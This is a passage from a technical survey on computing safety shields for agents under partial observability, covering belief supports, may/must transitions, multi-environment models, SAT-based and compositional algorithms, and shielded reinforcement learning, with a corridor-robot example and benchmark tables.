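In the third case, "left" can slide the robot two places, but the model only allows for a slide of at most one. Suppose the robot is in place 3 and its support is {3}. The model's shield allows "left", which changes the support to {2, 3}. The robot may actually have slid to place 1, but the support does not contain place 1, so the shield allows "left" again and the robot may fall into the pit.

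If "left" moves the robot one place with probability 0.75 and two places with probability 0.05, the robot falls within these two moves with probability

0.05 · 0.8 + 0.75 · 0.05 = 0.0775.

The first term covers a long slide to place 1 followed by any successful move. The second covers a normal move to place 2 followed by a long slide. The robot gets no warning in either case, because it sees "corridor" after the first move, as the model predicts.

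A shield for the corrected model would allow "left" only when the support is {3}. After one move left, the support would be {1, 2, 3}, and the shield would block "left" from then on. Carr and colleagues note that one generally cannot construct a shield with the same hard guarantees from a model that is less complete than an overapproximating one.

### When an observation exposes a wrong model

The updated support is empty when none of the states that could follow in the model can produce the new observation. The proof above rules this out if the model contains every true transition, observation and starting state, so an empty support proves that at least one of these is missing. It cannot reveal an extra transition, because extra transitions only add states to the support.

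In the long-slide case, the robot's support is {2, 3} before its second move to the left, and the model predicts that the robot will see "corridor" afterwards. If the robot falls, it sees "pit" instead, and the support becomes empty too late to prevent the fall. A mark on the floor of place 1 would help. If the robot slid from place 3 to place 1, it would see the mark, which it could not see at place 2 or place 3. The support would then become empty one move before the fall, and the robot could wait until someone corrected the model.

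An empty support does not always mean danger. Suppose the robot knows it is in place 1 and moves right twice, but the model omits the possibility of overshooting by one place. The robot may overshoot to place 3 and then dock. The support is then empty, because the model allows only places 1, 2 and 3 after two moves, but the robot is where it should be. An error can also disappear unnoticed. If the robot slides to place 1 while its support is {2, 3} and then successfully moves right, it is in place 2, and the support is correct again.

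Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, build monitors for machines whose motion is continuous. A monitor compares successive sensor readings with what the model permits and switches to a fallback controller if they do not fit. It has to switch while the fallback can still prevent a collision. Checking the safety property itself and stopping the program when it fails may be enough for ordinary software, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that this does not work for a physical system, because a collision cannot be undone.

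They prove that the system can recover from a bad control decision if the fallback replaces it before it takes effect. The result is weaker when the model of the physics is wrong, because the error can be seen only after the system has departed from the model's predictions. Recovery is then guaranteed only if the fallback intervenes when the deviation begins. If the first visible deviation is the corridor robot's fall, the fallback has no chance to prevent it.

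Imprecise sensors make deviations harder to detect. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, a quantity can only grow, so a second reading lower than the first contradicts the model. But if each reading can be off by 0.1, the second can be up to 0.2 lower without contradicting the model. The monitor must allow such differences to avoid false alarms, so it will miss small real drops.

### Transitions that may exist and transitions that must exist

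An engineer can get a reach-avoid guarantee without an exact graph by keeping two lists. The may transitions include everything that could happen, and the must transitions include only what certainly can happen. The true graph lies between them:

must transitions ⊆ true transitions ⊆ may transitions.

The engineer assumes that every may transition can occur when judging safety, but relies only on must transitions when judging progress towards the goal. Test runs are a natural source of must transitions, and physical limits can supply the may transitions.

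*A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced the distinction, which engineers first used to specify software. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a measurement system that must be able to poll its sensor and may also keep a log. A program satisfies the specification if it has all the required behaviour and only allowed behaviour. The paper also discusses specifications in which some required behaviour is not allowed. It may be impossible for any program to satisfy these. In a model of a robot, such a conflict would mean that someone had observed a transition that the model's physical limits exclude, so either the record of that transition or the limits would be wrong.

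Suppose the corridor robot can see its place and may overshoot by one place when it goes right. The engineer has seen it move from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but nobody has tested the door yet:

| Robot is in | "right" may lead to | "right" must be able to lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, dock | 3 |
| 3 | 3, dock | nothing known yet |

If the agent cannot leave goal states, the engineer can find the states from which the goal is guaranteed as follows:

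1. Let Y be the set of all states that are not bad.
2. Let X be the set of goal states. Repeatedly add any state in Y that has an action whose may transitions all lead to states in Y and at least one of whose must transitions leads to a state in X.
3. If X is smaller than Y, replace Y with X and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

With the table above, X contains only the dock, because no must transition leads there. The procedure therefore guarantees nothing for places 1, 2 and 3. If someone sees the door open once, the transition from 3 to the dock becomes a must transition. Step 2 then adds place 3, place 2 and place 1, in that order, and the robot is sure to dock, whether or not it can overshoot or its wheels ever slip. However, the two lists do not help with the imagined backward slip. As long as that slip remains a may transition, "right" is unsafe in place 1, and the engineer has to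 find a reason to exclude the slip.

De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, use both lists to reach one of three verdicts on a two-player game: the first player can certainly win, the second player can certainly prevent this, or the model doesn't determine the outcome. The verdict for the corridor is unknown until the door is tested, because the robot can dock if the door works and cannot if someone has locked it. "Unknown" is more useful than a plain "no" because the engineer learns that more information could settle the question. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) extends may and must transitions to systems with many agents.

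De Alfaro and colleagues also let a must transition lead to a set of states. For example, an engineer may know that "right" can move the robot forward from place 1, but not whether it moves one place or two. The engineer then knows that at least one of place 2 and place 3 is a possible successor, but not which. In step 2, the engineer can use this knowledge once both places are in X.

### Must transitions in continuous systems

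*Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2021) applies may and must transitions to continuous systems divided into cells. A may transition leads from one cell to another if the system can reach the second cell from at least one point in the first. A must transition exists if the system reaches the second cell from every point in the first with probability at least ε, for some fixed positive ε. Because ε is fixed, this probability can't shrink toward zero over repeated attempts.

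In the continuous corridor described earlier, with cells one metre long, "right" has no must transition from place 1. A robot just inside place 1 has almost no chance of reaching place 2 in one move, and a robot near the far end cannot stay in place 1.

Smaller cells solve the problem. From position x, the robot lands between x + 0.6 and x + 1.0. If a cell runs from a to a + 0.25, the robot can reach the whole interval from a + 0.85 to a + 1.0 from any point in it, and that interval lies within the cell three further on. If all errors in the range are equally likely, the robot lands in this interval with probability 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, wherever in the first cell it starts. So each quarter-metre cell has a must transition towards the dock.

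Majumdar and colleagues model the remaining uncertainty as a game. The controller chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses which outcomes are possible, within the limits set by the two lists. One of these outcomes then occurs by chance. The opponent can add a harmful may transition, but it cannot remove a must transition. Their program was up to about 150 times faster than an earlier tool that computes bounds on every transition probability, although part of the speedup may come from the different programming languages.

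### When the state is hidden

The same idea works with belief supports. The engineer makes two changes to the earlier procedure for the reach-avoid region. First, the agent uses all may transitions to update its support, and the engineer uses them all to check which actions are safe. Second, the engineer uses only must transitions when looking for a path to the goal from each state in a support.

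This gives a guarantee for every true graph between the two lists. The proof at the start of this section shows that the true state stays in the support and the support stays in the region. Every state in these supports has a path to the goal that uses only allowed actions and must transitions. An agent that gives each allowed action at least some fixed positive probability therefore reaches the goal almost surely, as in an exact-graph model.

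If a robot starts in {1, 2} and may overshoot, the support after one move to the right is {1, 2, 3}, unless the robot has docked. Once someone has seen the door open, a path of must transitions leads from each of the three places to the dock. The shield allows "right" throughout, and a robot that chooses at random among the allowed actions docks almost surely. Carr and colleagues' guarantee for exact graphs does not cover this case, because the model may contain extra transitions.

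The procedure can miss policies that work. Since it allows the possible outcomes to change at every step, it treats the unknown part of the system like an opponent who sees the true state. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) shows that in such games, a deterministic policy that depends only on the support can fail even when another deterministic policy wins. An algorithm can find those winning policies by converting the game into one without hidden information, but the new game may be exponentially larger.

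### When one of several known models is true

The opponent's freedom to change the system is often unrealistic. Suppose the dock's door has two buttons, and the engineer knows that exactly one can open it. Neither button gives a must transition, so the procedures above cannot guarantee that the robot will dock. But if the working button stays the same, a robot in place 3 can keep pressing both in turn.

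*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies agents that see the state but do not know which of several candidate models is true. The candidates share their states and actions but can have different transitions. They might come from experts who disagree, or describe different positions of an obstacle. The task is to find one policy that reaches the goal almost surely in every candidate.

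The agent keeps a set J of candidates that are still possible. When it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it updates this set to

J′ = { i in J : Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) > 0 },

where Pᵢ is the transition function of candidate i. If the robot presses button A and the door opens, it can rule out the candidate in which only B works. If the door stays shut, it may rule out nothing, because the right button may also fail sometimes.

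A candidate that the agent has ruled out never becomes possible again, whereas a belief support can grow, as when the corridor robot goes left from {3} and has to consider {2, 3}. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this difference to prove that their problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can decide it with a polynomial amount of memory. The corresponding problem for POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete. However, the policy may need memory that is exponential in the number of candidates. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of requirements, the problem takes polynomial time when the number of candidates is fixed. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) had already given a polynomial-time algorithm for reaching a goal with two candidates.

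Candidates with the same graph but different probabilities are never ruled out this way. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 in one candidate and 0.7 in the other, and the agent has one chance to guess which candidate is true. The agent can bring its chance of guessing correctly as close to one as it likes by tossing the coin more often, but that chance never equals one. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) studies both standards of success, probability equal to one and probability arbitrarily close to one, and shows that the agent does not need to choose at random for either.

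If the state is hidden as well, the engineer can treat each pair of a state and a candidate as a single state of a larger POMDP. The candidate stays the same throughout the run, and the agent does not observe it. If one candidate has exactly the true graph, a policy that wins from a support containing all candidates also wins in the true system. The earlier algorithm for reach-avoid regions then applies unchanged.

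The drawback is the number of candidates. Ten transitions that may or may not exist give up to 1,024 graphs. With five places in the corridor, that makes up to 5,120 pairs of graph and place before the engineer forms any supports. For tasks with rewards, *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) presents exact and approximate algorithms that maximise the reward in the worst candidate. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that with a fixed deadline, this problem remains in PSPACE, as it is for a single POMDP.

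An engineer can avoid most of this growth by listing separate candidates only where reaching the goal depends on them. In the corridor with two buttons, the overshoot can remain a may transition because the robot docks whether or not it overshoots. Only the buttons require separate candidates, which gives two candidates and ten pairs.

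## Computing winning regions for larger models

The procedures for finding winning regions go through every belief support, and n states that look alike form 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Obstacle(8), a test maze with only 65 states, has about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports because most of its states look alike. Checking each support once would take about nine years at a billion per second. Since the problem is EXPTIME-complete, no algorithm can be fast on every system. Faster algorithms therefore rely on features that many practical systems have, such as simple policies that work or areas with few connections between them.

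### Decision diagrams

A computer can write a belief support as a row of bits, one for each state, where 1 means that the agent may be in that state. A yes-or-no test on these bits can then define a set of supports. A decision diagram stores this test as a flow chart that checks one bit at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. In a corridor with thirty places that look alike, more than half a billion supports leave out place 1, but a diagram can describe all of them by checking only the first bit.

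The saving depends on the set having a simple pattern. Junges and colleagues described the belief-support model in this form and gave it to Storm, a standard program for analysing probabilistic systems. Within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, Storm solved only three of their twelve test models, those with 37, 270 and 331 states. They explain that the diagrams compress the model but don't use known facts about winning regions, such as that every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning.

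The method as described also does not track the individual states, so it would wrongly accept {2, 3} as winning in the corridor with the step.

### Searching for one small policy

A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Chatterjee and colleagues use such a solver to search for a single winning policy without building the belief-support model. They begin with memoryless policies, which choose an action based only on the latest observation. Whether such a policy wins depends on which actions it sometimes takes, not on how often it takes them, so the solver has finitely many policies to choose from.

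In the slightly simpler notation of Junges and colleagues, the formula has these variables:

- A(z, a) is true if the policy sometimes takes action a when it sees observation z.
- C(s) is true if the system can reach state s under the policy.
- P(s, j) is true if the policy can lead from state s to the goal in at most j steps.

The constraints tie the variables together:

1. For each observation, the policy takes at least one action.
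2. C is true for every state in which the system may start. If C(s) is true and the policy sometimes takes action a in s, then C is also true for every state that can follow.
3. P is true for the goal at every j. For any other state s, P(s, 0) is false, and P(s, j) is true exactly if the policy sometimes takes an action that can lead from s to a state s′ for which P(s′, j − 1) is true.
4. If C(s) is true, P(s, k) is true as well, where k is the longest path that the engineer wants to consider.

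For the corridor robot that starts in {1, 2}, the solver must choose which actions to take on seeing "corridor". If it included "left", constraint 2 would make C(pit) true, and constraint 4 would fail because no path leads from the pit to the dock. The solver therefore has to exclude "left" and include "right", while "wait" is optional. Place 1 is three steps from the dock, so the formula has a solution if k is 3 but not if k is 2. Finding no solution is conclusive only if k is as large as the number of states. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest trying small values of k first, since these often suffice and keep the formula short.

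If no memoryless policy wins, the engineer can give the policy a few memory states. The action then depends on the memory state, and further variables specify how the memory changes after each action and observation. For a fixed number of memory states, the search is NP-complete, which is generally thought to be much easier than EXPTIME-complete.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared their SAT-based method with an earlier program that builds the belief-support model explicitly. In the Hallway tests, a robot has to cross a grid with barriers and traps, which requires two memory states. The earlier program solved a grid with 3,573 states in 129 seconds but exceeded the 30-minute limit on one with 4,189. The SAT solver solved one with 39,273 states in 1,157 seconds. In the Escape tests, where a robot must never let another agent catch it, the SAT solver took 60 seconds for 6,564 states and the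 earlier program took 689. The difference was smaller for a rover that collects rock samples, where the SAT solver took 79 seconds for 25,173 states and the earlier program took 197.

These times don't include generating the formula. Chatterjee and colleagues also set k and the amount of memory by examining each problem beforehand, and a user with an unfamiliar system would have to guess them.

### Growing a region with shortcuts

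A single policy from a single starting point is also too little for a good shield, which should leave the agent as many safe choices as possible. Junges and colleagues therefore run the solver repeatedly and let each new policy build on those it has already found. They illustrate this with a small maze:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 | | 10 | | 11 |

Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad. The agent sees only the directions in which it can move, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike. An agent with the support {6, 8} has to go north, because going south from either cell leads to a bad cell. To reach the goal, it later has to go south from cell 7. A memoryless policy cannot do both, so the solver finds no memoryless policy that wins from {6, 8}.

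It does find one for {1, 5}. The agent goes east from cell 1, west from cell 5 and south from cells 3 and 7. Cells 2 and 4 also look alike, so the agent picks east or west at random in them until it reaches cell 3.

The algorithm now adds an action to every cell, called the shortcut, which means following the known policy from then on. In the model, the shortcut leads straight to the goal from cells where the known policy wins, and to a bad state from all others. The solver can then find a memoryless policy for {6, 8}, which is to go north and then take the shortcut in cell 1 or cell 5. To carry out this plan, the agent has to remember that it has switched policies, so the shortcut adds memory that nobody had to specify in advance. The plan even wins from {6, 7, 8}, since going north from 7 leads to cell 3, where the known policy also wins.

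The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Ask the solver for a policy that wins from at least one support not contained in any known winning support. The policy may use shortcuts, but it has to use the same one in all states that look alike.
2. Keep the policy's choices fixed and ask whether it also wins from further states.
3. For each observation, collect the states from which the policy wins, and store them as a winning support.
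4. Make the policy available as a shortcut and return to step 1. Stop when the solver finds nothing new.

Junges and colleagues also remove the limit k. They replace the variables P(s, j) with one number per state. From every reached state, the policy must be able to move to a state with a lower number or into a shortcut. The numbers can be arbitrarily large, so paths can have any length without making the formula longer.

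Every support the algorithm stores is winning, because the solver has found a policy for it. An engineer can therefore stop the algorithm at any time and use the region found so far. However, the algorithm may miss winning supports, because it builds the region up from the goal instead of deleting losing supports from the full set.

For example, suppose a robot stands at a door with two buttons, A and B. As long as it alternates between them, each press opens the door with probability 1/2, but pressing the same button twice in a row sets off an alarm, which the robot must avoid. The robot can observe only whether the door is open and whether the alarm has gone off. If it knows which button was pressed last, it can win by alternating. But a memoryless policy would risk pressing the same button twice in a row, and no shortcut helps. To add the situation after a press of A, the algorithm must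 already have a winning policy for the situation after a press of B, and vice versa. It can therefore add neither, and it stops with only the open door in its winning region.

The engineer can solve this by adding one bit of memory to the model, which doubles the number of states. With enough memory, the algorithm finds the largest winning region, but the model may become exponentially larger.

### Model sizes and run times

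Junges and colleagues tested the algorithm on six kinds of grid world. In Rocks, for instance, a robot has to collect a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one, and in Refuel, a rover with imprecise readings of its position and battery has to cross a grid. The table shows one model of each kind, with times in seconds. The last column is for their own version of the search for one small policy, run with the best settings they found by hand.

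| Model | States | Belief supports | Shortcuts, until nothing new | Shortcuts, until the start is winning | One small policy, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(6) | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | over 900 |
| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 | 2 | under 1 |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 |
| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 | 11 | 8 |
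| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 | under 1 | 195 |

The decision diagrams failed on all six. The search for one small policy was sometimes faster than the shortcuts, but only with the right settings. When Junges and colleagues fixed the settings at two memory states and paths of at most 30 steps, the search solved four of the twelve models. Obstacle(8) needs five memory states.

The winning region can grow greatly if the algorithm keeps running after it finds that the start is winning. In Obstacle(8), the region grew from about 4.5 × 10⁹ to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ supports in half a minute. Junges and colleagues report that the algorithm found the largest winning region on their test models, although the computation with decision diagrams finished within the limits on only three of the twelve.

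The number of supports is a poor predictor of the time required. Avoid(7,4) and Obstacle(8) have about the same number, but Avoid(7,4) took 25 times as long. The formula grows with the number of states and transitions, and the number of rounds depends on how complicated the winning policies are.

### Splitting a model into parts

Another way to handle a large model is to split it into smaller ones. To build compositional shields, Carr and colleagues divide the states of a system into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. They add boundary states to each part, namely the states outside it that the system can enter from it in one step. They make these states absorbing, so in that part's model the system never leaves a boundary state once it enters one, whatever the agent does. They then compute one shield for each part, in parallel if desired. While the agent runs, each shield receives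 the states of the current support that lie in its part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields allow.

Their theorem states that an agent that obeys these shields never enters a bad state. Every state in the support belongs to some part, and the model of that part contains everything that can happen in the next step. At least one shield therefore blocks any action that could lead to a bad state. But the theorem does not guarantee that the shields leave any action allowed, and the algorithm does not check this.

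The boundary states are one source of trouble. Suppose the corridor robot can see its place, and from place 3 it slides into a second pit whatever it does. If the engineer cuts the corridor between places 2 and 3, place 3 is a harmless end point in the first part, so the first shield allows "right" in place 2. Once the robot reaches place 3, the second shield blocks every action, and the robot slides into the pit. A shield for the whole corridor would have blocked "right" in place 2. The engineer could avoid this by computing the second part first and treating place 3 as bad in the first, but then the parts would no longer be independent.

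The shields can also contradict each other when the state is hidden. In the corridor with two pits and no brakes, the same cut puts places 1 and 2 in one part and place 3 in the other. A robot that starts in place 1 and goes right twice has the support {1, 2, 3}. The first shield allows only "right", because the robot may be next to the left pit, and the second allows only "left", because it may be next to the right pit. The shields share no allowed action, so the run is stuck. The computation for the whole corridor would have shown in advance that the task is impossible.

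The proof uses a separate state estimator for each part and relies on these estimators together tracking the same states as an estimator for the whole system. This does not follow from the construction, because an estimator that treats place 2 as absorbing does not track the robot's move from there into place 3. The agent can avoid this problem by tracking its support in the whole model and then dividing it among the shields, as Carr and colleagues describe elsewhere in the same work. This takes little memory, since the agent stores only one support at a time.

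For the reach-avoid requirement, Carr and colleagues give a procedure but no theorem. Most parts of the model do not contain the goal, so the agent needs a substitute goal in each of them. In the pseudocode, any exit from such a part counts as one. If a room had one door towards the dock and another into a dead end, both would count, and a robot that took the second would never dock. The accompanying text is stricter and counts only exits into a part that connects to one with a goal. Even then, the robot might enter that part at a place from which it cannot continue, so the engineer still has to check that the robot can get from each local goal to the next.

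Splitting saved a lot of time on larger models. Carr and colleagues used 4 parts for Obstacle and Refuel and 16 for Evade and Intercept, and stopped any computation after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

| Model | States in the whole model | Time whole (s) | Time in parts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timed out | 1,605 |
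| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | timed out | 860 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | timed out | 1,609 |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 |

Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other approaches, but their figures show a smaller difference. The largest model they solved whole has 10,368 states. Of the models they solved in parts, the largest with a listed size has 49,235 states, 4.7 times as many. They also solved Evade(16,2) in parts, which took 9,601 seconds, but could not determine its full size. If the number of states grows with the fourth power of the grid's width, as the number of pairs of positions does, Evade(16,2) is about 16 times as large as Evade(8,2). The claim might hold for the number of belief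 supports, which grows much faster than the number of states, but they do not report that number.

They chose the cuts by hand to suit each grid. They suggest that a program could find good cuts by looking for groups of states with few transitions between them, which would also leave fewer boundary states where the shields could conflict.

### Letting an opponent choose the hidden state

An engineer can also avoid belief supports by merging all states that produce the same observation. In *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction*, Winterer, Junges and colleagues turn the result into a game. The agent chooses an action based on its latest observation, and an opponent then chooses which of the merged states the system is in. A policy that does well against every choice of the opponent does at least as well in the true system, where chance determines the state.

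The method can miss good policies because the opponent may make choices that contradict what the agent has already seen. In the corridor, the opponent can put the robot back in place 1 before every move. The robot can still avoid the pit in this game, but it can never be sure of docking. In the true corridor, it would dock almost surely by going right.

The approach works better if the agent knows its own position and is unsure only about other things. In Winterer and colleagues' tests, a robot crosses a room without hitting a vacuum cleaner that moves at random and is visible only from nearby. They maximise the probability of success, so they need the cleaner's movement probabilities. On a 5 × 6 grid, an existing POMDP program took 4,215 seconds to find a success probability of 99.45%, while solving the game took about half a second and guaranteed 97.85%. The existing program ran out of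 memory on a 6 × 6 grid, but the game gave an answer for a 50 × 50 grid in less than an hour.

In a corridor 4 cells wide and 100 long, the guarantee fell to 83% because the opponent could repeatedly move the unseen cleaner in front of the robot. When Winterer and colleagues added a rough record of where the cleaner could be, the guarantee rose to 98%. This record is a coarse belief support, so the engineer can choose how much of the support to track and how much to leave to the opponent.

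### Newer algorithms

Zhou and colleagues reduce the belief-support model before analysing it. They first find the regions in which an agent that sees the state could stay forever and keep fulfilling its task. They then discard every support that overlaps none of these regions. Among the rest, they compute only the winning supports in which the agent can remain, since all other winning supports almost surely lead to these. Their largest model, with 43,200 states, took about 190 seconds.

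That model also has 7,200 different observations, so on average only six states share an observation. If the states are spread evenly across the observations, they form about 450,000 supports, far fewer than the 65 states of Obstacle(8) form. A rock-collecting robot model with 3,136 states but only 244 observations took 105 seconds.

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems that have infinitely many states and actions, so listing supports is impossible. Their program, Verena, treats the outcome of each action as an opponent's choice, so it needs no probabilities. It looks for a few numbers that the agent can remember in place of its support.

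In their example, a robot flies towards a wall with two openings, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It can change its height by up to 1 per step, but it gets only one height reading, from a beacon that always reads exactly 1 too high or always exactly 1 too low, and it never finds out which. If it remembers the reading and adds its later changes in height, it gets a number w, and its true height is either w − 1 or w + 1. It only has to steer w to a value between 1 and 2, such as 1.5. Its height is then 0.5 or 2.5, and both are in an opening.

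Verena finds such a memory by examining short safe runs and looking for a common pattern in their supports. It then applies the usual deletion procedure to the values of the memory. If this fails, it tries again with longer runs. As in an overapproximating model, the remembered numbers may stand for too many states but not too few. Too many can still ruin the result. For example, if the robot remembered only that its height is somewhere between w − 1 and w + 1, it could not rule out hitting the wall between the openings.

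Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems, including drone flight, spacecraft landing and computer network traffic control. Verena solved 29, either by finding a safe policy or by proving that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. On problems with finitely many actions, they compared it with SPIAR, an older program that lists the actions one by one. As the number of actions grew, SPIAR exceeded the 300-second limit on two of three kinds of problem, while Verena stayed well below it. Across all 45 problems from both sets of tests, Verena, which learns what to remember, solved 44, while a version that stored only the last two or three observations solved 27.

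Verena computes policies only for the avoid requirement. It can handle a goal with a fixed deadline, such as passing through an opening at the seventh step, by treating a miss as a bad state. For a goal without a deadline, it would also have to verify that the goal remains reachable from every state that the memory represents.

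## Blocking unsafe actions during learning and planning

A shield often allows several actions. A learning algorithm or a planner can then choose among them to seek high rewards, while the shield keeps the agent in the winning region.

### Attaching a shield to a learning agent

Carr and colleagues attached shields to standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. A state estimator updates the belief support from the last action and observation.
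2. The shield looks up the actions it allows for this support.
3. The program masks all other actions, so the agent cannot choose them.
4. The agent takes one of the remaining actions, receives a reward and a new observation, and learns from them as usual.

Suppose the corridor robot has the support {1, 2}, and its neural network gives "left" a probability of 0.5, "wait" 0.2 and "right" 0.3. The mask sets "left" to zero and rescales the other two to 0.4 and 0.6. Some algorithms estimate the value of each action instead of a probability. With these, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate among those the shield allows.

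An engineer can use the partial model to give the agent the support as an extra input, to restrict the agent's actions with the mask, or both. Carr and colleagues show how the extra input helps with an example in which an agent sees orange or blue early on and must choose the matching action much later. The support still differs between the two cases when the agent chooses, so the agent doesn't have to learn to remember the colour.

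For instance, turning on a light is usually harmless but is dangerous during a gas leak. If the support distinguishes the two situations, the agent can learn the difference sooner, but it still has to cause an explosion first. The mask blocks the action during a leak before the agent has any experience.

### Violations with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues tested both aids in six simulated grid worlds:

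| Domain | Task | States | Time to compute the shield (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze with traps, starting from an uncertain place | 37 | 2 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without colliding or running out of energy | 270 | 6 |
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock without collecting a dangerous one | 331 | 19 |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | 4,232 | 142 |
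| Intercept | Catch another robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner while keeping away from patrols | 5,976 | 167 |

The experiments used five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, a version of SAC for discrete actions, and REINFORCE. The table below shows the number of violations for REINFORCE, which learns from complete episodes (attempts at the task). Each number is a total over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six domains. An episode can contain at most one violation.

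| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the requirement in 63% of episodes while learning and in 20% afterwards. Violations persisted after training partly because an agent that maximises reward can learn to accept risks. In one Obstacle run, a DQN agent was unsure which column of the maze it was in. It valued going south at 784, more than any other direction, because south was a good move from most of the places where it might be. It went south twice and hit a trap. When its support contained only places in the dangerous column, it valued going south at −456.

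The shielded agents had a correct graph and committed no violations, as the theory predicts. This shows that the software worked as intended, but not how a shielded agent would perform if its model had extra or missing transitions.

### Why shielded agents often learned faster

In most of these domains the agent receives a large reward only at the end of a successful episode, so an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. Carr and colleagues describe a system in which the first action leads to one of three regions. The first is a dead end, the second always leads to the goal, and the third usually does but sometimes ends in a bad state. An agent that chooses at random enters the second region in only one of every three episodes. It may also learn to prefer the third region if the path to the reward is shorter there. A reach-avoid shield lets the agent enter only the second region,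 so every sufficiently long episode ends with the reward.

In Obstacle, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, and 95% of its episodes ended with a large penalty. With the shield, an agent moving at random reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so even an untrained agent often received the reward.

Giving the agent the support as an extra input also sped up learning, but less than the mask did. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent that saw only the latest observation took about 2,000 episodes to learn to estimate values well, while one that also received the support learned to do so quickly. Carr and colleagues then gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would allow. A shielded agent with only the observation still did far better. This is plausible because the unshielded agent has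 to learn what the list means, whereas the mask blocks unsafe actions from the first step.

When the agent could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six domains even without a shield, so hidden states caused much of the difficulty. Extra rewards for getting closer to the goal sped up early learning but could worsen the final result, apparently because they encouraged unshielded agents to take risks. DQN and DDQN struggled to find the best policy even with a shield. In the later work on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues again report that shielded agents needed fewer training episodes, especially when rewards were rare.

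### Tasks where the shield helped little or did harm

In Evade, the shield barely improved the agent's reward. It often blocked nothing, and when it did block a move, the agent usually had an equally good alternative, such as going east instead of south or scanning the grid for the other robot. The collisions it prevented were also so unlikely that an unshielded agent rarely lost reward by risking them. The shield is still useful when the probability of a collision must be zero.

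Even a shielded agent rarely received a reward in Evade before it had learned anything. An agent moving at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and in 8% with it.

In Refuel, the shield reduced performance when episodes were short. An unshielded agent could often reach the goal in fewer than 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The shielded agent had to turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy. It might need several attempts before the random movements were favorable, so a short episode could end before it reached the goal. The disadvantage disappeared with longer episodes.

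### Removing the shield after training

An engineer may want to remove a shield because it is too cautious or because the accidents it prevents are tolerable. Carr and colleagues add that a trained network is easier to verify formally without a shield. If the network uses the support as an input, however, the engineer can't simply remove the state estimator as well.

In their reward plots, they removed the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 episodes. If the same schedule applies to the table, the 1,867 violations after a sudden removal all occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, so about 47% of those episodes had a violation. This is not much better than the 63% for agents that never had a shield. A shielded agent has never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions, so it has not learned to avoid them. For example, a corridor robot that the shield always stopped from going left from place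 1 has learned nothing about the pit.

Gradual removal applied the shield with a probability that fell from one to zero over time. The agent could occasionally take an action the shield would have blocked and receive the penalty, while the shield still prevented most other mistakes. This cut violations during learning to 27, or about 0.5% of episodes, and five occurred afterwards. Rewards stayed close to those of agents that kept the shield. However, the agent learned to avoid bad states by sometimes entering them, so gradual removal is unsuitable where even one violation is unacceptable.

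### Pruning a planner's search tree

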